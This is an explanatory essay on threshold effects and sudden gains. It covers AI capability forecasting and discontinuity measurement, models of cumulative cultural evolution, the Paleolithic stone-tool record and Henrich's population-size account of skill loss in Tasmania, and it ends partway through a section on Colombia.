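# Thresholds and sudden gains in culture, technology and AI

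## What a threshold is and how a jump is measured

According to threshold accounts of progress in human culture and technology, ability stays flat or improves slowly for a long time, then passes a critical level, and many new abilities follow within a short period. Researchers have proposed such accounts for stone tools, for the gap between humans and other apes, and for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The general claim is that progress comes through a succession of thresholds, each of which makes new abilities possible, and that AI will progress in the same way.

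*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI will probably cross such thresholds. Its main evidence is that a human brain is much like a chimpanzee brain at three or four times the size, yet only humans have reached the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares's wider case about the danger of AI does not depend on thresholds. Thresholds matter for how much warning people get. If AI's abilities can jump suddenly, people who wait to act until it looks nearly as capable as a human may have little time left.

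### Cumulative culture and the ratchet

The claim about culture starts from cumulative culture, the term anthropologists and psychologists use for knowledge and skills that people keep and improve over generations until no one could invent them alone. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed device that lets a wheel turn only one way. Someone invents a crude tool and others copy it. Later someone improves it, others copy the improvement, and the group does not return to the cruder version. The earliest bicycles, for example, had no pedals, and riders pushed themselves along with their feet. Later makers put pedals on the front wheel, then ran a chain to the back wheel, then added air-filled tyres. A child today learns to ride on a bicycle that already has these improvements.

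Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, define cumulative culture by four minimal conditions: a new or altered behaviour appears, others learn it socially, it improves performance, and the cycle repeats. Meerkat pups that learn from adults to eat boiled eggs fail the last condition, because no meerkat improves on the habit. Homing pigeons meet all four. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton review, researchers paired an experienced bird with a novice, then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with another novice. The last pairs flew shorter routes than the control birds. By this minimal definition, cumulative culture is not confined to humans. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, say that human culture differs in having no ceiling. It keeps producing new kinds of things, whereas a pigeon route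 can only get closer to the best line home. They argue that human culture changed from bounded to open-ended in recent evolutionary history, which is a claim about a threshold.

Tomasello's ratchet does not require sudden gains. His account allows people to use a tool unchanged for many generations before anyone improves it. But that improvement may be small, so explaining a burst of new abilities requires some further mechanism.

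### Where thresholds come from

In a threshold effect, a small change in one quantity produces a large change in another once the first passes a certain level. At least four mechanisms can produce this effect.

With a gate, progress on one dimension has no effect until another dimension reaches a minimum. Aeroplanes got faster for years without breaking the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly the necessary distance of about 1,600 miles. Once they had that range, the first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record liner (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

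A chain is a task in which every step must succeed. The steps' chances of success multiply, so a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a task that nearly always fails into one that usually works.

A dependency exists when one invention makes others possible. In an example from Mesoudi and Thornton, the motor car gave tyre makers a new range of designs to explore.

A feedback loop sustains its own growth once gain exceeds loss. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with nuclear fission. A little more uranium raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above one, and a reaction that would have died out keeps growing instead.

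Some of these thresholds give more warning than others. Anyone who plotted the range of aeroplanes before 1919 could have seen the threshold approaching, and Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that is harder to foresee. They suggest that general intelligence in humans may have required many components, each good enough, and that present AI may lack one, such as long-term memory. Ability would then rise abruptly once a laboratory supplied the last component, and nobody can say how near that is because nobody knows what the components are. This is possible, but it is a conjecture about an unidentified component, and no amount of smooth progress beforehand could refute it.

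In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) agree that threshold effects exist and call them the most compelling argument for future jumps. But they expect the effect on general ability to be minimal, because when thousands of researchers work on a problem, the work divides into many parts. If the whole needs every part, then after a breakthrough in one, progress is still limited by the others. If the parts can substitute for one another, a sudden gain in one is only a fraction of the total.

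The bottleneck argument and the missing-piece argument both describe a system with several necessary parts. They differ on whether another bottleneck lies close behind the one researchers have just removed. Neither side can settle that from the structure alone, so Shah and colleagues also appeal to history, in which large jumps appear to be rare, though how rare depends on how one counts them.

### Converting a jump into years

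A threshold is a mechanism, whereas a discontinuity is a pattern in data, a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Either can occur without the other. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and the best explanation Grace can find is that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good.

The standard procedure for measuring discontinuities comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the details. The researchers pick a measure and collect the historical records for it. They work out the average rate of progress up to the latest record, ask how many years that rate would have needed to reach the new one, and subtract the years that actually passed:

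discontinuity = years of progress at the earlier rate − years elapsed

They call discontinuities of ten years or more substantial and those of a hundred or more large. Because the measure subtracts expected progress, the discontinuity is zero if a field stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress in one step.

In an invented example, the heaviest load that any crane could lift was 100 tonnes in 1900 and 200 tonnes in 1950, and a new crane lifted 800 tonnes in 1955. Three simple curves pass exactly through the first two records: a straight line that adds 2 tonnes a year, an exponential that doubles every fifty years, and a hyperbola. The hyperbola is 10,000 divided by the number of years left until 2000, so it grows ever more steeply, approaching infinity as that year nears.

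| Earlier trend | Forecast for 1955 | Year the trend reaches 800 tonnes | Years of progress since 1950 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 210 tonnes | 2250 | 300 | 295 years |
| Exponential | 214 tonnes | 2050 | 100 | 95 years |
| Hyperbolic | 222 tonnes | 1987 | 37.5 | 32.5 years |

The three curves give nearly the same forecast for 1955, but the size of the jump varies ninefold between them. On the hyperbola, even a crane of unlimited strength would be at most 45 years ahead, because the curve reaches unlimited strength by 2000. AI Impacts generally fits only straight lines and exponentials, and favours exponentials when in doubt, so it would probably report 95 years, just short of a large discontinuity. The choice of curve matters as much with real data. Grace estimates that the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of trend on the usual assumptions, but only 11 or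 13 years ahead if ship size was following a hyperbola, as the Royal Navy's largest ships seem to have done.

For this reason AI Impacts separates out the discontinuities it calls robust, which are those a researcher judges to be a clear departure from an established trend. Where the earlier records are sparse or erratic, a new record that misses the fitted line is less surprising, so it has to miss by more to count as robust. The invented crane is a doubtful case because 800 tonnes is well over three times the highest forecast, but two records hardly establish a trend. Another researcher could judge the same case differently.

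A jump measured in years of progress is harder to achieve in a fast-moving field such as AI. If a measure already doubles every year, an advance must exceed its forecast by a factor of 1,024 to count as ten years ahead, so a gain that would astonish users could fall far below the cut-off.

The method also excludes measures that start at zero, because they produce trivial jumps. The first scooter of a given brand, for example, counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters. But "new abilities" are often things that no earlier system could do at all. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that an important new ability should also move some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right for economic effects, though a broad measure may respond years after the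 ability first appears.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

A level shift is a one-off jump in a measure, after which growth continues at the old rate. If the 800-tonne crane is a level shift, the record keeps doubling every fifty years and reaches 1,600 tonnes in 2005. A slope change is a lasting change in how fast the measure grows. If the 1955 crane had lifted only the expected 214 tonnes, but the record had then started doubling every ten years, it would have reached nearly 6,900 tonnes by 2005.

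AI Impacts' method could miss that second history altogether. With a new record every year, each one represents five years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the one year elapsed leaves four, which is below the cut-off. If only one record per decade had survived, the same growth would appear as a discontinuity of forty years. AI Impacts handles slope changes by starting a new, faster trend at the third point, after two surprises in a row, so in the first years after a jump nobody can tell from the measure alone which kind of change has occurred. Grace tentatively found that the two kinds often occur together, which makes them even harder to tell apart early on.

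Usefulness can jump even when the underlying ability improves gradually. Boats may improve by small steps for centuries, and the step that finally brings the next island within reach changes the lives of the people on board far more than the one before it. AI Impacts doubts that such cases are common. Suppose a gun were a hundred times more useful if its bullets flew at just over 500 metres per second. Gun makers at 100 metres per second would then work on reaching 500 until the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed would jump, but the value a buyer got for the money would not. Nuclear weapons partly fit this reasoning, since they far exceeded earlier explosives in power per unit of mass but were not clearly cheaper for the same destruction. However, the reasoning assumes that makers know in advance what speed they need. If nobody knows where the threshold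 is, makers cannot plan their spending around it, and usefulness may jump.

Progress over time is also easily confused with progress relative to inputs, meaning the computation, data and research effort that go into AI. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably as inputs rise, but not necessarily over calendar time. Suppose that 1,000 researchers raise some measure of ability by one point a year, and that AI systems then begin to do the work of another 9,000. If progress is proportional to research effort, ability now rises by ten points a year. A graph of ability against time bends sharply, while a graph against cumulative research effort is a straight line. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that automated research, if it comes, will cause a large jump over calendar time, but they expect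 no such jump relative to inputs.

Shah and colleagues need to assume that AI progress is smooth relative to inputs because they want to test safety measures on each generation of AI before the next arrives. They can tolerate some surprises, but a single step in inputs should not take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success, and sudden gains should be infrequent and confined to narrow skills. They acknowledge that smooth progress may still leave people too little time to react, and they expect that safety work would have to rely on AI to keep pace. The assumption is difficult to check. Analysts can count computation in operations, but research effort has no such unit, especially when AI systems supply part of it, so a real jump relative to inputs could be mistaken for an unrecorded rise in effort.

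## Stasis and bursts in the stone tool record

Stone tools are the longest record of human technology, and archaeologists have often described it as a series of standstills broken by sudden change. The oldest known tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the start of the Oldowan tradition to about 2.9 million years ago. Oldowan toolmakers struck sharp flakes from a lump of stone called the core. From about 1.75 million years ago, Acheulean toolmakers shaped the core itself on both faces to make handaxes and cleavers. By about 300,000 years ago, people in Kenya and South Africa were using the Levallois technique, preparing the core so that a later blow would remove a flake of a planned shape.

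Archaeologists divide the Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, into three periods. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) dates the Lower Paleolithic to between 3.3 million and 300,000 years ago, the Middle to between 300,000 and 45,000, and the Upper to between 50,000 and 10,000. For most of this time people made a few kinds of tools that looked much alike across whole continents and over many generations. The best-known burst is the transition from the Middle to the Upper Paleolithic, when a few general-purpose tools gave way to large sets of specialised ones made from a wider range of materials. Smaller changes occurred within the periods. In southern Africa, for example, people made the stone points of the Still Bay industry between about 77,000 and 70,000 years ago.

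Older explanations attribute the bursts to causes outside culture. A change of climate could have made old tools useless and new ones necessary. One population, or one species, could have replaced another and brought its own tools. The palaeoanthropologist Richard Klein proposed that a change in human cognition about 50,000 years ago made people more inventive. His proposal is close to a threshold account, because a single change in the mind makes many new tools possible at once.

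Madsen and Lipo (2014), in *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information*, report that only a minority of specialists still believe there was a single Upper Paleolithic revolution. Much of what seemed new in the Upper Paleolithic had forerunners in the Middle Paleolithic of Africa and the Near East, and Neanderthal sites contain many forerunners too. Features of modern behaviour also appeared and then disappeared, which is hard to explain by a lasting change in the brain alone.

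### Lucky leaps and the tools that follow

A culture may also produce bursts without an outside cause. *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) simulates a population of N people who invent and forget tools over many time steps, each of which can stand for a generation. Most earlier models treated inventions like genetic mutations, arriving independently at a constant rate. The people in this model instead have three ways to invent.

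A lucky leap is a rare, large invention that does not depend on the tools already in use. At each time step, every person has the same small probability, p, of making one. A toolkit innovation is a tool that a lucky leap makes useful. In Stanford University's *Biologists trace how human innovation impacts tool evolution*, Kolodny gives the example of a raft, which leads people to invent a paddle, tools for mending the raft and new methods of offshore fishing. Each lucky leap in the 2015 simulations has between 1 and 20 toolkit innovations, and the probability of inventing one of these is typically at least ten times that of a lucky leap. A combination joins a lucky leap to a tool that people already have. Only a fraction, u, of combinations are worth keeping.

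Suppose that people never lose a tool, and that they find all the companions and combinations of a lucky leap as soon as it occurs. If L is the average number of toolkit innovations per lucky leap, and only lucky leaps combine with one another, the expected number of tools after t time steps is

expected tools = pNt + pNLt + ½u(pN)²t²

The terms count lucky leaps, toolkit innovations and combinations, in that order. Lucky leaps and toolkits grow in proportion to time. Combinations grow with its square, because each new lucky leap can join with all the earlier ones. In an invented population of 100 people, let each person have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lucky leap per time step, let each leap bring ten toolkit innovations, and let a fifth of combinations be useful:

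| Time steps | Lucky leaps | Toolkit innovations | Useful combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

These averages rise smoothly, but any single history shows bursts. In the invented population, a lucky leap comes about once every hundred time steps and brings its ten companions with it, then little happens until the next one. Later bursts are larger, since the hundredth lucky leap yields about 20 useful combinations and the thousandth about 200. If people can also build new combinations out of old ones, growth becomes exponential.

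The steps appear because companion tools depend on lucky leaps, but only if people also find those tools much faster than they make the leaps. Kolodny and colleagues think this condition is realistic. When they slowed the companion inventions down, the curve became smoother, and in the extreme case almost a straight line.

Loss can be sudden too. At each time step the population loses any given tool with probability q/N, where q sets the rate of forgetting, so a tool that more people know is safer. When a population loses a lucky leap, it also loses the toolkit and combinations that go with it. People who still have rafts will soon reinvent a lost paddle, but a population that has lost the raft must wait for another lucky leap. The number of tools a population keeps depends on how widely knowledge is spread as well as on the number of people. In one simulation, a tenth of a population of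 100 knew every tool and the rest knew half of them. That population kept about as many tools as one of fewer than 75 people who all knew every tool.

In the 2015 model, climate mainly causes tool loss. If the environment rarely changes, people accumulate tools that suit only present conditions, and the next change can wipe out most of them. Frequent changes leave a population with more general tools and smaller losses.

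### Innovations that move the steady state

A population that forgets as well as invents does not accumulate tools for ever. It approaches a cultural steady state, the number of tools at which invention and loss balance. With n lucky leaps in use, the population gains pN new ones per time step and loses nq/N. Setting the two equal gives the steady state for lucky leaps, and similar reasoning gives the other two:

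lucky leaps = N²p / q

toolkit innovations = N²pL / 2q

combinations = N⁴p²u / 2q²

The number of lucky leaps grows with N² because a larger population both invents more and forgets less. The same is true of toolkit innovations, but their formula has a 2 in the denominator because they can disappear in two ways, either alone or along with their lucky leap. The number of combinations grows with N⁴ because the same two effects apply and the number of lucky leaps available to combine also grows with N².

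The formulas indicate how the steady state scales but don't reliably predict its actual level. With the published settings of one 2016 simulation, they give about 2,600 tools (400 lucky leaps and 2,200 toolkit innovations), whereas the simulated population settled at about 480 tools.

In 2016, Kolodny and colleagues used the steady state to explain the largest bursts. A few lucky leaps are game-changing innovations, which alter the rates of cultural evolution itself. Farming can feed more people, which raises the population size N, and writing can preserve knowledge, which lowers the loss rate q. A population 1.4 times larger supports 1.4² = 1.96 times as many lucky leaps and toolkit innovations, and 1.4⁴ = 3.84 times as many combinations. Halving the loss rate doubles the lucky leaps and toolkit innovations and quadruples the combinations. The result is a level shift, in which the population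 accumulates tools quickly until it nears the new steady state.

The 2016 model therefore produces small bursts after ordinary lucky leaps and large ones after game-changing innovations. In the model, a standstill can mean either that the next lucky leap has not happened yet or that people are inventing and losing tools at the same rate.

The sizes of the simulated bursts are not evidence about the past, because the modellers chose the ranges for each innovation's effects so that the changes would show clearly on a graph. Each game-changing innovation multiplied the population by a random factor between 1.2 and 1.6, or the loss rate by a random factor between 0.5 and 0.9. The modellers also left combinations out of the published runs for simplicity.

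The model can also produce a record without steps. In two runs with identical settings, the number of tools levelled off between game-changing innovations in one population, but climbed more or less continuously in the other because these innovations happened to come close together. Finding either pattern in the archaeological record therefore gives the model little support.

The lengths of the periods are harder to explain. The Lower Paleolithic lasted about 3 million years, the Middle about 255,000 and the Upper about 40,000. In the simulations, innovations that raise the population arrive at a constant average rate, which gives no reason for the periods to shorten. The rate stays constant because a larger population makes more lucky leaps, but each is less likely to increase the food supply, since the population already uses more of its habitat. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that the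 periods would shorten if game-changing innovations became more likely as culture grew more complex. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to fit the record.

### Other models that produce bursts

A model that can produce bursts does not show that its mechanism produced the ones in the record, and several quite different mechanisms can produce them. Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, need no great leaps at all. In their model people copy one another's choices, and inventions are random changes for better or worse. One setting, J, measures popularity bias. At J = 1 people copy each option in proportion to its popularity, and above 1 they favour popular options more strongly than that. Another, β, measures how clearly people can see which option is better. When J exceeds 1, a new tool must beat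 the established one by a minimum margin before anyone is likely to copy it:

minimum improvement = (J − 1) / β × ln(N − 1)

With J = 1.5, β = 0.25 and 1,000 people, the margin is about 13.8 units of usefulness, while at J = 1 it is zero. Improvements smaller than the margin die out, so the culture stays the same until a large enough one appears. If the bias grows too strong, progress stops altogether.

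Evidence could distinguish this account from the lucky-leap model. Here a larger population produces more inventions but also raises the margin, to about 18.4 units for 10,000 people, whereas in the lucky-leap model a larger population only helps. Vidiella and colleagues also found that the variety of choices in use increased just before each jump, which does not happen before a lucky leap. Archaeologists could look for such a rise before a burst, but they would need many closely dated layers to see it.

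Culture can also change suddenly when traits depend on one another. In *Epistasis between cultural traits drives paradigm shifts in cultural evolution*, Pascual, Aguirre and colleagues (2019) model each person's culture as six yes-or-no traits, with people imitating a trait more readily if it fits with their others. The environment changes very slowly. The population adapts smoothly if the value of each trait is independent of the others, but if the value of one trait depends on another, the population can stay the same for a long time and then switch abruptly, in one case reversing five of its six traits. A slight change in climate could therefore cause a large change in culture.

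After these switches, the old culture does not return even if the old environment does. In the lucky-leap model, by contrast, a population that loses a game-changing innovation falls back towards its earlier steady state. The features of modern behaviour that came and went fit the lucky-leap model better, though their apparent disappearance could also reflect gaps in the finds.

Contact between populations and teaching may also explain bursts in the record. *Greater than the sum of its parts* extends the lucky-leap model to several populations, and more contact between them can lead to large bursts. Madsen and Lipo built a simulation in which nobody can copy a skill without its prerequisites, much as a child needs subtraction before long division. In the simulation, populations build up richer sets of skills when skilled people often teach the missing prerequisites. A modest change in how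 people taught could therefore have had large effects on their tools.

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, study how growth without a ceiling could begin. They represent a society's technology by one string of ones and zeros and its needs and problems by another. The closer the match between the strings, E, the more effective the technology. The society's resources are

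resources = (length of needs × E) − (length of technology × (1 − E))

If both strings are 100 digits long, a match of 0.6 yields 60 − 40 = 20 units, and a match below 0.5 results in a loss. Each attempt to change the technology or the needs uses up resources, and a society that runs out stops developing. About 98% of runs ended that way. In a small minority, a society gained enough resources to try many more changes, found more useful ones and so gained still more resources. Some societies stayed simple for a long time before this feedback loop began.

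The 98% is an average over all the settings that the researchers tried, including many in which societies adopt changes almost at random. Each simulated society also has no neighbours to trade with or learn from. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how unlikely human history was. The model does show that a long standstill followed by accelerating growth need not involve a single great invention.

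### How sudden the changes were

Kolodny and colleagues themselves warn that sparse finds can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose that people add one new type of tool every 5,000 years, and that archaeologists find three sites, 100,000, 95,000 and 50,000 years old. The second site has one more type of tool than the first, and the third has nine more than the second, so a steady process looks like a standstill followed by a burst.

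Real gaps can be much longer. The oldest known Oldowan site is about 2.9 million years old, but Key estimates statistically that the Oldowan began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. If so, its first 250,000 to 540,000 years are missing, a gap roughly as long as the Middle Paleolithic or longer. The record also consists mainly of stone, because wood and bone seldom survive. The few finds in those materials include systematically made bone tools from 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points from 800,000 years ago, and wooden spears and structures from at least 400,000 years ago. All date from the long Acheulean, so people were inventing things while their handaxes changed little.

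The transitions look less sharp in detail, and Key describes them as gradual and overlapping. Toolmakers in southern Africa, for example, were planning the removal of large flakes about 900,000 years ago, long before the Levallois technique was common. *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues, 2024) reports that in southern Jordan the amount of cutting edge that toolmakers produced rose only after a delay, which suggests that not everything changed at once. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of the Jaljulia site in Israel, also notes that some differences between sites may arise because research groups define a prepared core differently.

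Counting the steps needed to make a tool depends less on such labels. Paige and Perreault (2024) counted these steps across the whole record in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, and compared them with an estimate of how complex a technology can get without cumulative culture. This baseline came from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stone tools made by inexperienced people in experiments, and random flaking. According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), toolmaking took 1 to 6 steps from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, which was within the baseline. It took 4 to 7 steps from then until 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 afterwards. The maximum rose by one step in more than a million years and then by eleven in the last 600,000.

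This is the best quantitative evidence for a burst in the stone tool record, but the burst began earlier than the standard periods would suggest. It started about 300,000 years before the end of the Lower Paleolithic and more than half a million years before Klein's date. Figures for three broad periods also cannot show whether complexity jumped or just began to grow faster. Nor do they test the lucky-leap model directly, because they measure the complexity of a method, while the model describes the number of tools.

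Other measures of complexity give different dates. According to *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences*, Acheulean toolmaking had more levels of nested steps than either Oldowan toolmaking or chimpanzee tool use. By that measure, a large gain came with the Acheulean, more than a million years before the rise that Paige and Perreault found. But Oldowan sequences contained more rules than Acheulean ones, so which tradition ranks as more complex depends on the measure.

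Biology may also have played a part. About 500,000 years ago, toolmakers began to prepare the edge of a core before striking it, which requires more hand force than any earlier way of handling cores. Key suggests that this method may not have been possible until hands were much like those of people today. Kolodny and colleagues think genes, environment and culture probably all contributed to the large changes.

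The standstill before 600,000 years ago may need a different explanation from the later ones. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individuals could have worked out how to make early stone tools without copying the method from others. On that view, toolmaking stayed simple because it never went beyond what one person could invent. The lucky-leap model, in which people build on a shared stock of tools, would then apply only to the later record. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that people ever lost the craft. Either unbroken teaching from one generation to the next or constant reinvention would leave such a record.

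## Population size and lost skills in Tasmania

In the lucky-leap model, small populations lose tools by chance. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that they can also lose a skill gradually, as copying errors degrade it, because too few people are good enough at it to make up for the errors. His main example is Tasmania.

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and isolated their descendants, some 200 km from the mainland, until the eighteenth century. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the islanders had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

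Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, but fish bones disappear about 3,800 years ago. The evidence that Tasmanians also lost warm clothing is less direct. Earlier Tasmanians had probably used some of their bone tools to make it, but the islanders whom Europeans met wore loose wallaby skins and greased their bodies, while people in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks. Stone tools, however, became somewhat finer over the same period.

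### The critical number of learners

In Henrich's model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, and copies vary by an amount β. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the most skilled learner.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. On this curve the average lies 0.577β above the most common value, and the best of N people is, on average, β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The most common copy falls short of the best person by α, so the average copy falls short by α − 0.577β. Average skill changes in each generation by the best person's lead minus this shortfall:

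change in average skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill accumulates only if the change is positive, which requires more learners than the critical number

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a typical skill. He starts with the 4,000 inhabitants at European contact and excludes children, older people and one sex, since men and women did different work. The table compares 800 learners with an illustrative group of 4,000 learners in contact with one another.

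| α/β | Critical number of learners | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.3β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.7β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.7β |

When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, a skill with a ratio of 8 starts to decay, while one with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, but more slowly. The Tasmanians could therefore have lost their hardest skills through isolation while their stone tools still improved. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so the difference comes entirely from the number of people learning from one another.

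Skill grows above the threshold and decays below it, but crossing the threshold does not produce a burst of growth. The change per generation depends on the logarithm of N, so a population ten times larger adds only 2.3β to it, and just above the threshold skill hardly grows. Henrich suggests that growth in the number of interacting learners should precede periods of rapid technological change, but on his formula alone, the change would build up over many generations.

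### Better copying and the threshold

A small improvement in copying can have the same effect as a large rise in population, because the critical number of learners depends exponentially on α/β. Eight hundred learners are too few to sustain a skill with an α/β of 8, but they could sustain it if their number slightly more than doubled or if α fell by just over 9%. For a population of fixed size, transmission fidelity (how accurately people copy a skill) therefore has its own threshold, and skill accumulates once α is below β(0.577 + ln N).

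Better teaching lowers the critical number if it corrects the mistakes that most learners make while leaving room for experiment. If it reduces α and β in the same proportion, the critical number stays the same and skill changes more slowly. If it only makes learners more alike, the critical number rises, because lucky improvements come from variation. For example, cutting β by a tenth raises α/β from 7 to 7.8 and the critical number from 616 to about 1,340.

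The speed of change also depends on whom people copy. Some studies of small-scale societies attribute 70 to 80% of craft learning to parents, while others suggest that parents have little influence. Henrich extends his model so that people copy the most skilled person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. The new formula is the old one multiplied by p, so change is slower but the critical number stays the same.

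That result holds only if children match their parents' skill on average. Suppose instead that copies of parents fall short as much as copies of the best person do, and that the spread of skill stays the same. Then p multiplies only ln N:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + p ln N)

If people copy their parents half the time, the critical number for a skill with a ratio of 7 rises from 616 to about 380,000. This makes Henrich's threshold much less secure if parents do most of the teaching and children copy them imperfectly.

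### What the Tasmanians lost

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) accept only one of the losses, that of bone points. People made these by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. After Tasmanians stopped making bone points, they still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. If that is right, the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the reverse of what the model predicts. Vaesen and colleagues call the boats seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them.

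The loss of fishing is doubtful too. One archaeologist has proposed that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue through the rest of the record while fish bones do not, and that it would be equally puzzling if the islanders had never fished. But if they never fished, the lack of fishing is not evidence that isolation made them lose a skill.

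The timing also fits the population-size explanation poorly. Bone tools lasted at least 6,500 years after the sea cut Tasmania off, or about 260 generations of 25 years. A skill that lost 0.7β per generation would have declined by more than 180β in that time. For the skill to have declined as slowly as the record suggests, either bone tools must have been only just too hard for the island's population, or the number of learners must have fallen long after the sea rose.

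Other researchers argue that Tasmanians gave up particular tools because they were not worth the effort in Tasmania's climate. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar resources. People there used bows, several kinds of barbed spear, seal nets and sewn capes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north, as his model requires. The harsher climate might also have given them more reason to make complex tools. But climate alone does not explain why Tasmania's food-getting tools scored less than half as high for complexity as the next simplest set among six foraging groups from temperate regions.

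Chance could also have removed some skills. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which the number of cultural traits builds up and then collapses at random times, although population size never changes. Henrich objects that if chance removed useful skills, people should have reinvented them later, but the Tasmanian record shows no such recoveries. In his model, someone may reinvent a hard skill many times, but it decays each time because others copy it badly.

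### Comparisons between societies

If population size limits culture, larger populations should have more complex tools. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports an early objection by the anthropologist Dwight Read, who pointed to small populations that maintain highly complex technologies. A single exception does not refute the model, because a small population can keep a hard skill if its members copy accurately enough.

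Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools or toolkits, and six did not. Four of the six found that complexity was related only to environmental risk, and a fifth found it was related to both risk and how much people moved around. Some other studies found no relationship between complexity and environmental risk, so risk doesn't explain every case either.

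Evidence from farmers and herders supports Henrich more strongly. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 such groups, those with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. The 2016 critique, which Mark Collard co-wrote, offers another explanation for this pattern. Larger societies often have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can master harder tasks because they practise them more. Specialisation raises complexity even though fewer people learn each skill.

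Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the critics had misunderstood the models and ignored much of the evidence. They objected in particular that the comparative studies used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours. The objection is fair, because N in the model is the number of people who learn from one another, which can far exceed the size of one group. But this definition also makes the model harder to refute, because unless researchers measure contact independently, they can explain any small group with complex tools by supposing that it had many contacts.

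Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, mathematically separated the size of the whole population from the number of people each person learns from. When that number is realistically small, population size usually has little effect on average skill, and the number of people learned from and the rate of copying errors matter more. Vaesen and colleagues add that the effect of population size depends on how people choose whom to copy. In simulations, population size made no difference when people copied the most common behaviour or only their parents, and it mattered only within a certain range when they copied at random.

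Adam Powell and colleagues adapted Henrich's model in 2009 to explain why the Upper Paleolithic transition came at different times in different regions. They argued that each region changed when its population density reached the level Europe had at the start of its transition. But Vaesen and colleagues cite later genetic estimates that the transition in Africa took place while the population was shrinking, and that the one in Europe began when the population was at a historic low. Both arguments depend on uncertain reconstructions of ancient populations, but the conflict leaves little support for population growth as the cause of the transition.

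### A possible threshold in Colombia

In the preprint *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026) propose that several technologies will appear close together only if enough people exchange ideas and the environment is stable. Below this population threshold, people may still invent things, but their inventions spread slowly and separately.

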